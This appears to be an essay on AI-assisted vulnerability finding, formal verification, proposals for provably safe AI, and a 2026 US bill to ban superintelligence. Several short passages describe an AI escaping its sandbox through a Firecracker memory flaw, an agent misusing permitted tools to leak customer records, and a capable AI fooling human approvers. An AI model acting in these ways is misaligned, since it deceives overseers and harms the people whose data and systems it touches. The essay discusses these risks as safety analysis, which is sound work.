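Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders will lose a contest with attackers to find bugs. It reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this terrifying because attackers need only one good bug, while defenders have to find them all. Galois works on formal verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

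Some arithmetic suggests that the conclusion is half right. Suppose a program has 500 flaws, defenders find and fix each with probability 95%, and an attacker finds each remaining flaw with probability 5%. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is

$$1-(1-0.05\times0.05)^{500} \approx 71\%.$$

If proofs rule out 70% of the flaws in advance, 150 are left and the chance falls to 31%. Defenders could achieve the same large improvement without proofs by finding 98.5% of the flaws instead of 95%. Patching could therefore still work, especially if defenders can run the best models on new code before releasing it. With a proof, however, they would know when a class of flaw was gone, whereas nobody knows what share of flaws a search has found.

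The 70% figure is realistic for memory errors. About two thirds of the individual flaws in Anthropic's list of public vulnerability records are reads or writes outside a block of memory, or uses of memory the program had already released. The others include a way to become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat without a password, and a way to forge certificates for any website and have the encryption library wolfSSL accept them. A proof that a program never crashes would not rule out either flaw, but a proof that it follows the right specification could, if someone had written that specification.

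Claude found a flaw in Firecracker, the program Amazon uses to keep customers' code in separate virtual machines, that could cause writes outside the permitted memory on the host computer. This kind of flaw might let an AI out of its sandbox. Firecracker has only about 50,000 lines, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists it among the widely used programs that people should try to verify first, along with SQLite, libcurl and zlib. Claude has since proved the Linux kernel's version of zlib correct. Whole operating systems are much harder to verify. By the essay's formula, verifying Linux's 40 million lines would take 128 million person-years, even starting from an optimistic eight person-years for the seL4 kernel. That estimate is probably far too pessimistic, but nobody has come close to a proof of that size.

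The people who need verified software also have to install it. Galois mentions that attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into the water system that serves more than five million people around Monterrey, Mexico. The cyber resilience essay points out that organisations running critical infrastructure are often slow to install even urgent security patches, let alone new code. The places where an attack would do the most harm may therefore be among the last to benefit.

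Some attacks need no flaw in the software at all:

- An attacker can persuade an employee to make a payment or install a program.
- Someone with a stolen password can log in. Amazon's Cedar will apply its access rules perfectly to a thief who has the manager's password.
- An agent can misuse functions that it has permission to use. If it may send email and read customer records, it can email the records to a stranger without breaking into anything.

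Engineers can limit the damage an AI agent can do, for example by giving it fewer permissions or requiring a second person to approve payments. A proof can show that the software enforces those limits, but not that the second person won't be fooled. A very capable AI might choose to fool people instead once the software around it became hard to break, so hardening the software makes attacks more difficult without setting an upper limit on what an attacker can do.

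### Proving that an AI system is safe

A more ambitious proposal would prove safety properties of the AI itself. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe what such a guarantee would need. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in that world model. Write W for the world model, A for the AI system and φ for the specification. The guarantee can take the form

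$$\Pr\nolimits_W(A \text{ violates } \varphi) \le \varepsilon,$$

where ε is a small probability that people have agreed to accept.

A warehouse robot makes a simple example. A learned model steers it, and a short ordinary program can override the model and brake. The world model assumes that obstacles stand still, that the sensors measure distance correctly, that the brakes respond within τ seconds, and that they slow the robot by at least a metres per second every second. The specification is that the robot never hits an obstacle. At speed v, it needs a stopping distance of

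$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time τ of 0.1 seconds and a braking deceleration a of 2 m/s², needs 1.2 metres to stop. If the program always brakes before the robot gets that close to an obstacle, an engineer can prove that the robot never hits anything, whatever the model outputs. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the model, much as with Bloomfield and Rushby's guards.

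If someone spills oil and the brakes manage only half the assumed deceleration, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop and hits the shelf, even though the proof was valid, because the world model it relied on was wrong. If δ is the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, the risk can only be guaranteed to be at most ε + δ. With ε at one in a billion and δ at 1%, the risk could be as high as about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower that limit.

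In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that proof is the only guaranteed safe path to AGI, because even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically or physically impossible. They propose using AI to extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets human requirements. Special hardware would run only programs that came with a valid proof. An untrusted AI could do most of the work, as long as a proof checker accepted the result.

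Part of this argument has held up, because models have become good at proofs much faster than most people expected. But the claim that proof is "the only path" is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't show that proof is the best way to make a powerful AI safer if nobody can produce a guarantee for one.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues against the proposal. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe the world correctly. Proof works well for a compiler, whose input and output are both symbols, but badly for the harms people fear most from advanced AI. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a reliable model of what it does inside a living body and accurate data about that body. Better AI might improve the model, but it couldn't remove the need for measurements. A guarantee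 about a physical device also requires ongoing inspection, because the owner might have altered the device.

Trained networks are also hard to verify, even when the input is purely digital. Researchers can sometimes prove that small changes to an image will not change a network's answer, but they can't prove that a vision system recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show one. Extracting a readable algorithm from the network would help, but nobody has done this for a whole large language model, and the resulting code might be too long for anyone to judge.

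Defenders reply that engineers can use cautious bounds, as bridge designers do, instead of a complete simulation of the world. For example, they can assume that brakes are much weaker than the real ones. They can also choose a guarantee that is easier to prove. A DNA synthesiser could refuse to make any sequence without a valid approval, and engineers could prove that its software enforces this rule without modelling any biology. This is a good answer for a device whose output can be controlled at a single point, although someone still has to decide which sequences to approve. An AI that talks to millions of people has no comparable point where a simple rule could block harmful persuasion.

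Dickson seems right about general AI acting in the open world, while the defenders seem right about bounded systems such as the robot. The three-part scheme is useful even where it fails, because developers who use it have to state which assumptions the safety of their systems depends on.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to try the approach. Dalrymple designed it with three strands: mathematical tools for writing world models and specifications, AI systems trained to use those tools, and trials in real industries. In late 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to invest heavily in specialised AI, because general models were improving so fast that they could probably do the same job, and put more weight on the tools. That was a sensible response to the progress in proof writing, but it brings back the difficulty with substitution,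 because the guarantees would now come from the same general agents that people want to make safe.

### The line in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Lawmakers who want to prohibit dangerous systems but keep useful tools have to define the difference. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to do this in a US bill they introduced in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

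Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public deployment. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

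This line depends on what a system can do, not on whether it follows written rules or whether it acts or only gives advice. A compiler and a Go program are clearly allowed. Karnofsky's tool AGI, which only displays its answers, would be illegal if it matched people across enough subjects, although Aguirre's scheme would count a system without autonomy as a tool. The sponsors have good reason to ignore the difference between advising and acting because, as Tallinn pointed out in 2011, a short program can turn a tool into an agent.

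*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the ban as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability, but the sponsors' summary also includes systems that only match it. Leading models already match people at a very wide range of tasks, so the summary's version could apply to some models now in use.

The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" characteristics. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to bypass restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this covers existing models. The sponsors' announcement said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI,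 which nearly matches the first characteristic. Reason also objects that the bill would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs, but the list may make those breakthroughs harder to achieve. A narrow model that designs proteins for new drugs might also help someone design a biological weapon, and the characteristic as described makes no exception for narrow systems. The ban on hacking ability causes a similar problem for hardening, because a model that can find flaws for a defender can usually find them for an attacker.

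Supporters would say the bill draws a broad line on purpose, because a rule that waits for harm would come too late for superintelligence. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Others who take the danger seriously think it goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and could accept a years-long pause, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. The bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress, and Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that improves itself.

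Even a narrower ban could affect the supply of verified software. The agents that write the longest proofs are general coding agents, and the same abilities let them speed up AI research. If the ban removed them, people could keep running code they had already verified, because neither the code nor the proof checker is an AI system. Updating that code would be harder, since people would have to repair the proofs by hand or with weaker models.
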